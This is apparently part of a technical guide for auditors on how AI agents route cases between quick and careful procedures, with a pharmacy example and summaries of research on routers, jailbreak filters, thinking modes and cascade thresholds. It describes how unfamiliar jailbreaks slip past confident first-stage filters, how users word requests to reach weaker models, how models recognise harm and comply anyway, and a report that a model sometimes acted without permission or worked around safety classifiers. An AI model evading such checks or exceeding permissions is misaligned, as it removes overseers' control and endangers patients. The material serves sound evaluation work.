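A router can misjudge a follow-up when it doesn't receive the earlier messages. Lo's *Auto Router v1.97* measures this failure in LiteLLM's own router, using 5,600 calls to the classifier that picks the model, with zero to ten earlier messages included. The most informative test used 36 follow-ups that made sense only in context. The classifier's choice of tier matched the reference label 14% of the time with no earlier messages, 47% with one and 78% with two. Further messages didn't help. Across the full set of short replies, including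 two earlier messages reduced the share sent to the cheapest tier from 66% to 30% and more than doubled the estimated bill. A drop in the bill can therefore mean that the router has started sending serious follow-ups to cheaper models.

Lo acknowledges that the labels favor this result, because they are based on the assumption that a short reply is as difficult as the work it approves. The labels also measure difficulty rather than stakes. Even with context, the classifier's output differed from the label on about one follow-up in five.

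The router now sends its classifier three earlier messages by default, but it cuts each to 200 characters and leaves out the agent's messages and all tool results. Suppose the pharmacy agent writes that it will approve 14 requests, including warfarin for a patient who has just started co-trimoxazole, and the pharmacist replies "Yes, go ahead". Only the agent's message mentions the antibiotic, so the classifier wouldn't receive that information unless the operator had changed the default. The same release stopped keeping a conversation on the model that handled its first message, so the approval can go to a weaker model than the one that wrote the plan. TrueFoundry avoids this by never moving a conversation to a weaker model.

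An auditor can find these cases with a simple search for user messages of fewer than about ten words that went to the cheap procedure and led to an action with lasting effects, such as an approval, a payment or a deletion. The most suspicious are those where the previous turn went to a stronger model.

### A first stage that is confidently wrong

A cascade escalates a case when its first stage is in doubt, so it gives no protection against a confident mistake. Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, studied filters that block attempts to make a language model break its rules. A 2026 revision includes a cascade with three stages: a list of known patterns, a cheap classifier based on word statistics, and a small neural network. The classifier gives each message a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (attack),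 and a margin, δ, determines what happens next:

- below 0.5 − δ, the cascade allows the message
- above 0.5 + δ, it blocks the message
- in between, it passes the message to the neural network

The hardest test used 3,196 attacks from collections that weren't used to train the classifier. The first two stages alone missed 2,307 of them, or 72%. Adding the neural network, with a margin of 0.15, reduced the misses to 1,910, or 60%. The network on its own missed only about 80 of the attacks, so nearly all of the 1,910 must have passed without reaching it. Rao and colleagues explain that the classifier gives almost no weight to words that weren't in its training data. An unfamiliar attack therefore gets a low score instead of an uncertain one.

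They also compared two margins. The table gives F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a filter catches most attacks and raises few false alarms.

| Test messages | Margin of 0.05 | Margin of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training messages | 0.911 | 0.912 |
| Disguised, for instance by altered spelling | 0.943 | 0.941 |
| From unfamiliar collections | 0.478 | 0.573 |

Disguised attacks caused little trouble, and the margin mattered only for unfamiliar attacks. An operator who tuned the margin on ordinary traffic would therefore see no benefit from the wider setting and might choose the narrower one to save time. The same could happen in a pharmacy that set its margin before doctors began prescribing a new antibiotic.

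For each known miss, the auditor should check how far outside the margin the first stage's score fell. If most misses were just outside, a wider margin would catch them. If they were far outside, as when the quick rule approves the warfarin without any sign of trouble, the selector needs information other than the first stage's score.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, tested one such source of information with two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful conversations, which had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. On one test set, the small version had an F1 of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. A perfect selector would use the large version only on the cases that the large version got right and the small one got wrong. These made up 5% of the test set, and the selector would have reached an F1 of 0.81.

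SafeRoute is a selector trained to recognize which cases need the large model, using the small model's internal activations. Lee and colleagues compared it with a rule that escalates a case whenever the small model's estimated probability of harm is between about 11% and 89%. Across six test sets, SafeRoute's average F1 for finding the cases that needed the large model was 0.50, compared with 0.35 for the rule. Three standard methods for correcting the small model's confidence lowered the rule's score to between 0.17 and 0.29. Lee and colleagues argue that even perfectly accurate confidence in a small model can't predict whether a larger one would judge the case correctly.

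An F1 of 0.50 still leaves many wrong choices, and the doubt rule did better on one of the six sets. SafeRoute's training also weights false alarms and missed harms equally. In the paper's main example, the small version raises a false alarm on a question about hiding a body in a video game. An auditor of such a selector should count missed harms separately from false alarms.

Lee and colleagues also proved a limit on how much wrong choices can cost:

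selector's average loss − perfect selector's average loss ≤ M × √(share of wrong choices)

M is the root mean square difference between the two models' losses, an average that gives extra weight to large differences. Wrong choices can increase the average loss by as much as M times the square root of the rate at which they occur. If the selector chooses wrongly in 1 case in 10,000, the increase can be as much as a hundredth of M. A very low rate of wrong choices therefore doesn't show that they do little damage.

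### A usage limit that changes the procedure

A dangerous case can also lose careful handling for reasons unrelated to the case. For example, the usage limits described in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card moved users to smaller models. Cloudflare lets operators limit both spending and the number of requests, and it counts these separately for each key, the credential an application uses to identify itself. If the pharmacy agent shares a key with a marketing tool, a busy week of promotional emails could use up the allowance for checking prescriptions.

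A monthly cap of $9,000 on deliberate reasoning would produce the example at the start of this section. Each of the 10,000 requests with the warning feature costs $1.00, so the agent would reach the cap after about 27 days of a 30-day month and use the quick rule for the last 1,000 requests. In the last three days, it would miss 6 of 20 dangerous requests with the feature (30%), compared with 3.6 of 180 (2%) in the previous 27 days.

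This failure is the easiest to see in the records if the auditor sorts them by time, because careful handling stops at the same moment for every kind of request and resumes when the period resets. The pattern doesn't show up in a monthly total. If the log records both the tier the selector picked and the tier that handled the request, the two will start to differ when careful handling stops.

Users can also word requests so that a router sends them to a weaker model. Bhatti and Vaddina include this threat in their analysis of safety routing.

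### Testing with pairs that differ only in the stakes

Past records may contain few dangerous cases, and those cases differ from safe ones in many ways. Pairs of test cases avoid both problems, but the co-trimoxazole and moisturizer pairs from the previous section differ in the right action as well as the danger. To isolate the effect of stakes, the two cases in a pair should differ only in how much harm a mistake would cause.

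Unlu (2026), in *Don't Start What You Can't Finish*, used a similar design to test whether an agent notices that it can't complete a request. The audit has eight families of four requests each. In one family, the agent has a table of quarterly revenue:

- The user asks for the net revenue in the second quarter, which is in the table, so the agent should answer.
- The user leaves out the word "net". The table has both gross and net figures, so the agent should ask which one the user means.
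- The user asks for a change to a spreadsheet that the agent can't open. It should request access.
- The user asks for fourth-quarter revenue, based only on a table that ends with the third quarter. The agent should decline.

Because the four versions share the same table and differ only by small edits, any difference in the agent's response is probably due to the obstacle. Unlu set the rules for writing the versions before running any model. Each blocked request had to have one main obstacle, and for the second and third types, a single clarification or permission had to remove it. Unlu then considered whether a reasonable reviewer could defend a different answer to each item, and checked that each repair worked.

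The audit tested one leading model with four sets of instructions. The table covers the 24 blocked requests.

| Instructions | Went ahead anyway | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 10 | 11 |
| Choose one of four named actions | 2 | 22 |
| Choose one and rate confidence from 0 to 100 | 0 | 14 |
| Go through a checklist, then choose one | 2 | 22 |

Asking the model to rate its confidence stopped it from going ahead, but it then tended to decline even when it should have asked a question or requested access. A low rating indicated a problem but didn't identify it. Naming the four actions worked as well as the checklist.

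These results are weak evidence about agents in use. Unlu ran the tests in a session that also contained the correct answers, so the scores with named actions are upper limits. In addition, a program scored the free-text answers by searching for keywords. The test design is more useful than the results, but it varies what the agent lacks, so an auditor has to adapt it to vary the stakes.

In the pharmacy, one pair could look like this. In both versions, the instruction is to approve the label if it matches the record.

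| Version | Record | Draft label |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Folic acid, one tablet once a week | Take one tablet once a day |
| High stakes | Methotrexate, one tablet once a week | Take one tablet once a day |

In both versions, the right action is to reject the label, and the mismatch is equally hard to spot. But taking folic acid daily would rarely do harm, while taking methotrexate, an arthritis medicine, daily instead of weekly can kill. A selector based only on difficulty would assign both the same procedure.

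The auditor scores the pair by checking in the logs which procedure handled each version, rather than relying on the agent's own account. If the model chooses for itself whether to think, the auditor should set beforehand how many thinking tokens count as careful handling. The results of 100 such pairs might look like this.

| High-stakes version | Low-stakes version | Pairs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
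| Careful | Quick | 62 | The choice follows the stakes |
| Careful | Careful | 21 | Safe, but perhaps wasteful |
| Quick | Quick | 12 | A dangerous case got the cheap procedure |
| Quick | Careful | 5 | The choice runs against the stakes |

The auditor should report two figures separately. First, the selector gave the cheap procedure to 17 of the 100 high-stakes versions, so the true rate for cases like these is probably between 10% and 26%. Second, it used the careful procedure for 83% of high-stakes versions and 26% of low-stakes ones, a difference of 57 percentage points. Both figures would be zero for a selector that always chose the careful procedure, which would be safe but resource-intensive. The difference would also be zero for a selector that chose either procedure with equal probability, but that selector would give half of the high-stakes versions the cheap procedure.

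To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the auditor needs only the pairs whose two versions were handled differently. If stakes made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of 62 to 5 would be almost impossible. Unlu used the same test to compare the ordinary instructions with the checklist. On ten requests, the model went ahead under one but not the other, and nine of those favored the checklist. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

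Methotrexate is well known to be dangerous, so a selector could pass by reacting to its name. The pairs should therefore also include less famous medicines that are just as dangerous. Some labels should match their records, so that rejecting isn't always right. A pharmacist who doesn't know the results should confirm that the two versions of each pair differ in stakes but not in difficulty. The test shows only which procedure each version received, not whether the careful procedure would have handled it better.

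The same pairs can test for each of the failures above if the auditor changes how they reach the agent:

| Possible failure | How to present the pair |
|---|---|
| The selector mistakes stakes for difficulty | As written, among ordinary requests |
| It judges a reply without the plan | Put the label in a plan that the agent has proposed, then answer both versions with "Yes, go ahead" |
| The first stage is confidently wrong | Use medicines that were not in the sample the operator used for tuning, and compare the first stage's score with the margin |
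| A usage limit changes the procedure | Send each pair twice, once before the agent reaches the limit and once after |

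## Testing whether the slower procedure is safer

Sending a dangerous case to the careful procedure helps only if that procedure handles dangerous cases better. The pharmacy figures are based on the assumption that deliberate reasoning misses 2% of dangerous requests and the quick rule misses 30%. If deliberate reasoning missed 35% instead, the pharmacy would pay $9,900 more to use it, and monthly misses among the 200 dangerous requests with the warning feature would rise from 60 to 70.

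Researchers have often compared the same language model with thinking on and off, mostly by testing which requests it refuses. Their results conflict, so an operator has to run the comparison on its own agent.

### The paired test

The tester needs a set of harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and a set of harmless ones that look similar, such as a nurse's question about the signs of an overdose. The model answers every request with thinking on and with thinking off, and nothing else changes. The tester then reports two error rates for each mode. Wrong compliance is the share of harmful requests the model complies with, and wrong refusal is the share of harmless requests it refuses. In the pharmacy, these correspond to approving dangerous prescriptions and holding safe ones.

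An agent may refuse a request once by chance, so each request needs several runs in each mode. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) collected 32 responses per request in each mode and compared the majority outcomes.

The tester should also check that the two modes differ. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models that keep reasoning when told not to, compares several ways of turning thinking off. The mildest uses only the official switch, while the strongest writes the start of the answer and has the model complete it. If answers in the "off" mode are long, the model may be reasoning in the answer itself. A model may also think very little when thinking is on. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that average thinking across five leading models ranged from 33 tokens per call for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

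To test adaptive thinking, the tester should compare all results from the adaptive mode with all results from the "off" mode, whether or not the model used its chance to think. Comparing the requests the model thought about with those it answered directly makes thinking look worse than it is if the model thinks mostly about hard requests. Some models have no "off" mode. According to Anthropic, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 is available only with thinking on. For such models, the tester can compare the lowest and highest effort levels.

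| Wrong compliance with thinking on | Wrong refusal with thinking on | What follows for escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls or stays the same | Escalation protects dangerous cases |
| Falls | Rises | The model has become more cautious, and a stricter instruction might achieve the same for less |
| Rises | Falls | The model has become more permissive, so escalating dangerous cases adds to the harm |
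| Rises | Rises or stays the same | The slower procedure is worse |

### Why one error rate misleads

A model that refuses every request never wrongly complies with one. A pharmacy agent that held all 200,000 requests would never miss a danger, but at $60 of staff time per hold it would cost about $12 million a month. A very low rate of harmful output therefore needs to be reported with the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate the company's harassment policy. That figure doesn't show how often the model refuses harmless requests, or how it would behave without thinking.

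ThinkSafe, one of the training methods that Ri and colleagues tested, shows how large the hidden change can be. It reduced wrong compliance in Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised wrong refusals from 6.0% to 44.6%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common dangerous requests are. Suppose a pharmacy procedure changed by the same amounts. If 1 request in 50 were dangerous, the pharmacy would wrongly hold about 34 safe requests for each miss it prevented, at a cost of about $2,000, which is less than the $5,000 loss from a miss. If 1 request in 10,000 were dangerous, it would wrongly hold about 6,900 safe requests per prevented miss, at a cost of more than $400,000.

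### Evidence that thinking helps

The best-known argument that reasoning makes models safer is OpenAI's December 2024 paper on deliberative alignment, subtitled *Reasoning Enables Safer Language Models*. Ri and colleagues describe the method as training a model to reason about explicit safety principles before it makes a decision that matters for safety. The hope is that a model that can reason first will recognize harmful requests more often without refusing harmless ones more often.

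*When Does Chain of Thought Improve Safety* (2026) notes that recent evaluations suggest reasoning models are generally safer than their ordinary counterparts, but asks whether this depends on how safety is measured. Comparing two models also can't isolate the effect of thinking, because their training differs.

A paired test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 avoids that problem. Anthropic generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests for each of 14 policy areas. It made them harder by disguising the intent of the harmful requests and adding elaborate justifications to the harmless ones. The table gives the error rates in the default mode and then with extended thinking.

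| Model | Wrong compliance | Wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89% → 0.75% | 0.06% → 0.02% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.87% → 0.58% | 0.95% → 0.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.56% → 1.65% | 11.69% → 5.32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.95% → 1.81% | 7.15% → 4.87% |

For the two Opus models, the rates of wrong compliance and wrong refusal both fell by more than the stated margins of error. Deliberative alignment was meant to produce this result, although the card doesn't attribute it to that method. Sonnet's wrong refusals fell by more than half, while its wrong compliance rose slightly, within the margins of error. Haiku became more permissive, with nearly twice as much wrong compliance and a third fewer wrong refusals.

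The changes on harmful requests are all smaller than one percentage point, and Anthropic ran the test on its own models, in English only. The direction of the change can also depend on the requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the earlier model's card, reports that thinking made Opus 4.5 refuse more of the standard set of harmless requests.

The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 does not compare results with and without thinking, since the model always runs with thinking on. For models with both modes, Anthropic now pools the results. The card does show the effect of the system prompt used on Anthropic's consumer site. With the prompt, wrong compliance fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while wrong refusals rose from zero to 0.34%. The test requests differ from those in the earlier card, but this fall in wrong compliance is several times larger than any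 change thinking produced there. An operator should therefore use the agent's real system prompt in both modes of a paired test.

Other comparisons of leading models also found small effects. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), thinking changed the refusal rates of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models by at most 1.5 percentage points. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* tested five models and found that thinking barely affected how much they agreed on moral verdicts. But it made three of the models more consistent in their judgments about people from different demographic groups, and made none less consistent.

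### A decision mostly settled before the thinking

Ri and colleagues present the most detailed evidence against relying on thinking. They tested four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on 2,500 harmful requests, chosen to be difficult, and 2,885 harmless ones. Four separate classifiers judged whether each final response was a refusal. The table shows error rates with thinking on.

| Model | Wrong compliance | Wrong refusal | Effect of turning thinking on |
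|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | Complies more |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | Complies more |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | Complies more |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | Refuses more |

Thinking left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the set. Where it changed outcomes, each model improved on one error rate and got worse on the other. Forcing the models to think longer than they otherwise would have made little further difference.

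To find out when a model decides to refuse, Ri and colleagues trained a probe on its activations at the first token of the thinking text, before it had written any reasoning. The probe predicted whether the final response would be a refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on refusals and on compliant responses, so guessing would score 50%. The first token itself predicted the outcome poorly. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near the end, which suggests that the model had largely decided by the time it began to think.

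They then tested whether later thinking could still change the outcome. For each request, they sampled eight thinking texts, cut each one off at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length, and generated eight final responses from each shortened text. If q is the share of those eight responses that are refusals, their measure of how open the outcome remains is

4 × q × (1 − q)

This measure is 0 when all eight responses agree, 0.44 when they split seven to one, and 1 when they split evenly. With only the first 20% of the thinking text, its average was already below 0.2 for every model, and it fell further as the text got longer. Most shortened texts therefore led to the same outcome nearly every time.

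The thinking text can still look like a debate. Ri and colleagues had three leading models label each sentence as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of thinking texts switched sides at least once. To measure the effect of each switch, the researchers generated 100 final responses from the text just before it and 100 from the text just after. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect, and about three-quarters of the switches happened when at least 95% of the responses already agreed. Switches that had an effect nearly always moved the responses in the same direction as the text.

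Given these results, an auditor who finds a careful discussion of risks in the thinking text can't assume it affected the decision. But the results don't show that thinking is useless. An early decision is fine if the request is clear, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge. The probe was also wrong in roughly an eighth to a quarter of cases, and the first fifth of the thinking text may settle some of those.

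Ri and colleagues tried nine methods that either added safety reminders to a model's thinking or trained it on examples of safety reasoning, and none lowered both error rates for any of the four models. An operator who adds "consider the risks first" to an agent's instructions should therefore check how many more safe requests the agent then holds.

### Models that recognize the harm and comply anyway

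Studies of the Qwen3 models, which let users switch thinking on and off, disagree about how thinking affects safety. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found that turning thinking on made all four models they tested wrongly comply more often. The rate rose from 9.8% to 15.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 7.6% to 23.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on mathematics problems also rose.

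Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, tested Qwen3 models on 1,128 harmful requests and found that the effect of thinking on safety depended on model size. Thinking made the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) riskier, mid-sized models safer, and the largest model (235 billion) riskier. They attribute the reversal in the largest model to a tendency to help with everything, in which the model treats a malicious aim as a reasonable assumption.

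Yan and colleagues tested four models, all between the smallest and largest that Gao and colleagues tested, so the two studies' results conflict for mid-sized models. The studies used different requests and scoring. Neither comparison included harmless requests, so the safer mid-sized models may simply have refused more requests of every kind. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether thinking will help.

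In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 80% of unsafe responses in their main analysis came after the model had recognized the harm while thinking. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%. In more than half of these cases, the model went ahead, assuming that a warning was enough. In most of the others, it reinterpreted the request as innocent. A pharmacy agent could fail the same way by noticing the antibiotic and then approving the warfarin with a printed caution, or by assuming that the doctor had already considered the interaction.

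Mao and colleagues didn't run the models without thinking, so they can't show that the reasoning caused the failures. Ri and colleagues' results suggest another explanation for some of the failures, that the model was already going to comply and wrote a justification. In either case, an audit should count what the agent did and give no credit for a risk it mentioned but didn't act on.

Thinking may also make a model more influenced by what it has just read. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-32B picked the less cautious choice.

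| What the model had read | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 39.4% | 33.3% |
| Unfavorable accounts | 15.0% | 3.1% |
| Favorable accounts | 70.6% | 88.1% |

A test with only bare questions would suggest that thinking makes this model slightly more careful. But after favorable accounts, the model was much less careful with thinking on than with it off. Agents constantly read emails, notes and web pages, so the test cases should include these.

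### When few false alarms are allowed

Some agents use a model as a detector that gives each case a danger score and flags those above a threshold. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors of unsafe text with thinking on and off. Thinking generally raised accuracy. But at a threshold that falsely flagged no more than 1% of safe texts, thinking cut the share of unsafe texts caught by the paper's specially trained detector from 40.0% to 13.8%. For QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, the share fell from 30.6% to 16.8%.

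This happened because thinking pushed the scores toward the extremes. In one example, the estimated probability that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. If safe texts like this one score as high as unsafe ones, a higher threshold can't remove the false alarms without missing unsafe texts.

In the pharmacy, a 1% false-alarm rate on the 190,000 requests without the warning feature would mean 1,900 wrong holds a month, so the operator might well insist on a limit that low. At that limit, a detector with the same catch rates as the trained one would find about eight of the 19 dangerous requests with thinking off and fewer than three with thinking on. The operator could accept a much higher false-alarm rate among requests with the warning feature, where the slower mode might be better. The paired test should therefore use the false-alarm rate the operator will allow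 in practice.

Thinking sometimes helped. When the task was to detect answers that a source didn't support, it raised QwQ-32B's catch rate on questions about COVID from 26.6% to 70.6% at the same 1% limit. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised the rate to 79.2%. Across this task's question sets, the average usually matched or beat the better mode, though it requires running both. Telling the model to flag a text only if it was at least 90% certain also helped the thinking mode, but didn't close the gap on unsafe text.

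### From refusing requests to acting safely

The evidence that thinking makes models less safe comes mostly from open models released by 2025, many of them small. The clearest evidence that it makes them safer comes from Anthropic's larger commercial models, which already made few errors without thinking. Differences in training may explain part of this contrast. When Yan and colleagues trained eight models on a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, wrong compliance rose by about 5 percentage points on average. Training on similar texts that required only copying had almost no effect. An operator who trains a model to reason better about its own field should therefore repeat the safety test afterwards.

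Of the four models Ri and colleagues tested, only GPT-OSS-20B complied with fewer harmful requests when it thought. It also refused more harmless ones. The model comes from the company that introduced deliberative alignment, which hints that training determines whether thinking raises or lowers compliance, but this is only one model.

A larger problem is that nearly all of these tests use requests that a model should refuse. The warfarin request is legitimate, and nobody is trying to deceive the agent. The danger comes from two facts in the record, and finding it is more like solving a problem than obeying a rule. Thinking made Yan and colleagues' models better at mathematics but less safe, so refusal tests may understate how much thinking would help the pharmacy.

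Those tests can also miss dangers that arise when an agent acts. Claude Opus 4.6 made very few errors of either kind in the paired test, but Anthropic reports in the same card that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission. In rare cases, Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish the user's task. More thinking could help an agent notice that it lacks permission or help it find a way around the obstacle, and a refusal test can't show which is more likely.

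An agent also often has options besides refusing and complying. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, a strict boundary between the two works especially poorly for requests that have both good and bad uses. The pharmacy agent, for example, can supply one week's tablets or phone the prescriber, so the tester should decide in advance which actions count as safe in each case.

For the pharmacy, the test could use 200 dangerous records and 200 safe ones that look similar, with a pharmacist confirming the right action for each. The agent should handle each record several times in each mode, with its usual instructions and tools but in a test copy of the system. Two hundred dangerous records are enough to distinguish a 30% miss rate from a 2% one. Confirming that the slower mode misses no more than 2% is harder. If the agent handles each dangerous record once and misses none, the upper limit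 of the 95% confidence interval is 1.8%, but a single miss raises it to 2.8%.

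## Setting the escalation threshold and sampling the rest

Once tests show that the slower procedure handles dangerous cases better, the operator has to decide how much doubt or danger should send a case to it. Most cases will stay with the quick procedure wherever the threshold is set, so an auditor also has to check a sample of those.

### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognize printed characters, published the standard rule for when a classifier should refuse to answer. Refusing has a fixed cost, such as having a person read the character, and a wrong answer costs more. The classifier should refuse when

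chance that its best answer is wrong > cost of refusing ÷ cost of an error

In the pharmacy, holding a request costs $60 in staff time and a miss costs $5,000. If the agent could only approve or hold, it should hold any request whose chance of danger is above 60 ÷ 5,000, or 1.2%. Passing a request to deliberate reasoning costs much less than holding it, but deliberate reasoning still misses some dangers. Together, these two facts give the lower break-even rate of 1 in 1,414.

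Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate without knowing any right answers. Suppose raising the threshold from 1% to 2% makes the classifier answer 1,000 more cases. Each has a 1% to 2% chance of being wrong, so they should add 10 to 20 errors.

Both results depend on accurate probabilities. Dou, Lian and Li (2026) point out in *Conformal Cascade* that language models tend to be overconfident, especially on the questions that would benefit most from escalation. If an agent using Chow's rule puts the chance of danger at 0.01% when it is really 2%, the agent will approve the request.

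### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats the cost of refusing as the same for every case. But the second procedure may be excellent on some cases and no better than the first on others. Methods for learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018, take this into account by passing a case on when

chance that the second procedure is right − extra cost > chance that the first is right

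Suppose escalating a case from the quick procedure to the careful one is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. On case A, the quick procedure is right 90% of the time and the careful one 99%. On case B, the figures are 70% and 71%. A rule that escalates whenever the quick procedure's confidence is below 80% would escalate B but not A. Learning to defer would escalate A but not B, because escalation adds 9 points on A and only 1 on B.

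Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 how to train such a selector by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. During training, the model gets credit for deferring on cases the second procedure got right. The operator therefore needs the second procedure's result on every training case. As with any selector, the training also has to weight errors by harm.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold using held-out cases, which have known answers and played no part in building the system. It guarantees an error rate even if the model's confidence is very inaccurate. Dou and colleagues apply it to a cascade of language models answering multiple-choice questions.

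They first calibrate each model. The model answers every held-out question 16 times, and the score of an answer is

score = 1 − share of the 16 responses that gave this answer

A low score means the model gave the answer often. With 199 held-out questions and an error limit, α, of 5%, the threshold is the 190th-lowest score among the right answers. If a new question comes from the same source, its right answer's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 200th among the 200 scores, so the chance that it is no higher than the threshold is at least 190 in 200, or 95%.

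The cascade then handles each new question as follows:

1. The smallest model answers the question 16 times.
2. The cascade scores every possible answer and keeps those at or below the model's threshold.
3. If exactly one answer remains, the cascade returns it and stops.
4. If several answers or none remain, the next model repeats the process with its own threshold.
5. If the last model can't narrow the set to one answer, the cascade returns that model's most frequent answer.

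Suppose the first model answers A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. The scores are 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. With a threshold of 0.50, only A remains and the cascade returns it. With a threshold of 0.80, A and B both remain, so the question goes to the larger model. A stricter error limit raises the threshold, so more answers remain in the set and more questions are escalated.

With K models, the cascade is guaranteed to accept a wrong answer at step 3 in at most K × α of all cases. Two models with α at 5% could accept wrong answers in up to 10% of cases, so an operator who wants 5% overall has to set α at 2.5%. Because the limit is a share of all cases rather than of accepted answers, a first model that accepts only 10% of questions with α at 5% could be wrong on half of the answers it accepts without breaking the guarantee. Answers returned at step 5 have no guarantee.

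Dou and colleagues tested pairs of models from four families on 18 question sets. With α at 10%, the Llama pair's answer sets left out the right answer no more than 12% of the time on six of the eight question sets reported in detail. The rate was exactly zero on four of those six, which a model can achieve by keeping every option. On the other two question sets, the rates were 12.4% and 13.0%, still within the guaranteed limit of 20%.

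The cascade was more accurate than the best simple rule in 49 of 72 comparisons, tied with it in 6 and was less accurate in 17. But Dou and colleagues chose the settings for both methods using the test questions, so the results don't show how well either would do for an operator who has to choose settings in advance. The larger model cost 2.7 times as much as the smaller one, so the cascade saved money only if the smaller model settled more than 37% of questions. With α at 10%, the share settled by the smaller Llama model ranged from 96% on an easy reading test to 0% on two of the hardest sets.

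The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the held-out ones. Dou and colleagues ensured this by splitting each question set at random, but a pharmacy can't do the same with next year's patients. After a change in prescribing, the operator would have to collect new cases and recalculate the threshold.

An overall error limit also gives almost no protection when dangerous requests are rare. Only 0.11% of the pharmacy's requests are dangerous, so an agent that approved everything would easily meet a 5% limit. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't protect subgroups, and they recommend calibrating separately for subgroups when the stakes are high.

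The pharmacy could do this with 49 dangerous requests. A classifier that takes little compute would give every request a danger score, and the agent would escalate any request that scores at least as high as the lowest of the 49. A new dangerous request is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 50, so it has a 2% chance of scoring below all the others and staying with the quick rule. That figure is an average over possible samples. Any one sample of 49 has an 8% chance of setting a threshold that leaves more than 5% of dangerous requests with the quick rule.

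If the classifier gives one of the 49 a score near zero, the agent will have to escalate almost everything. The guarantee would still hold, but the operator would save almost nothing and would know that the classifier needs better information. It is a more serious problem if the 49 come from incidents that somebody noticed, because the guarantee then doesn't cover kinds of danger that nobody notices.

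### Two thresholds in a filter for Gemini

Google DeepMind has published a detailed example of a cascade for a safety task. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a filter that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The first stage is a probe that reads the activations Gemini 2.5 Flash has already computed for the request. The second is a language model that reads the request and decides whether it is an attack. The cascade uses two thresholds:

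- at or below the lower threshold, it treats the request as harmless
- at or above the upper threshold, it treats the request as an attack
- in between, it asks the language model

The uncertain zone can be asymmetrical. To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every request to the language model. They then hand requests back to the probe from both ends of the scale, beginning with those that add the least error for each call saved.

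The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. A cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. At the setting with the lowest error, the cascade sent 8% of requests to Flash according to the main chart, but about 3% according to an appendix. The confidence intervals for most settings overlap, so the advantage over Flash is uncertain.

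The table shows the error rates of the two stages when each works alone.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Missed attacks** | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long requests | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
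| Known tricks for evading safeguards | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither stage is better in every case, so combining them can beat either one alone. For the same reason, sending more requests to Flash increased the cascade's error past a certain point.

The thresholds depend on the weights that Kramár and colleagues chose. They weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because nearly all of Gemini's traffic is harmless. Similar weights would suit the pharmacy's requests as a whole. A miss is 83 times as bad as a wrong hold, but safe requests outnumber dangerous ones by about 900 to 1, so an extra percentage point of false alarms is about 11 times as bad as an extra point of misses. Among requests with the warning feature, where 1 in 50 is dangerous, an extra point of misses is worse than an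 extra point of false alarms. If an operator used the same weights for that group, the thresholds would let too many dangerous requests through.

A threshold can fail badly when new cases differ from the cases used to set it. In the same study, the researchers set each probe's threshold on short requests, and one earlier type of probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks in very long requests. The probe in the table avoids this because its design prevents a long text from diluting a short harmful passage.

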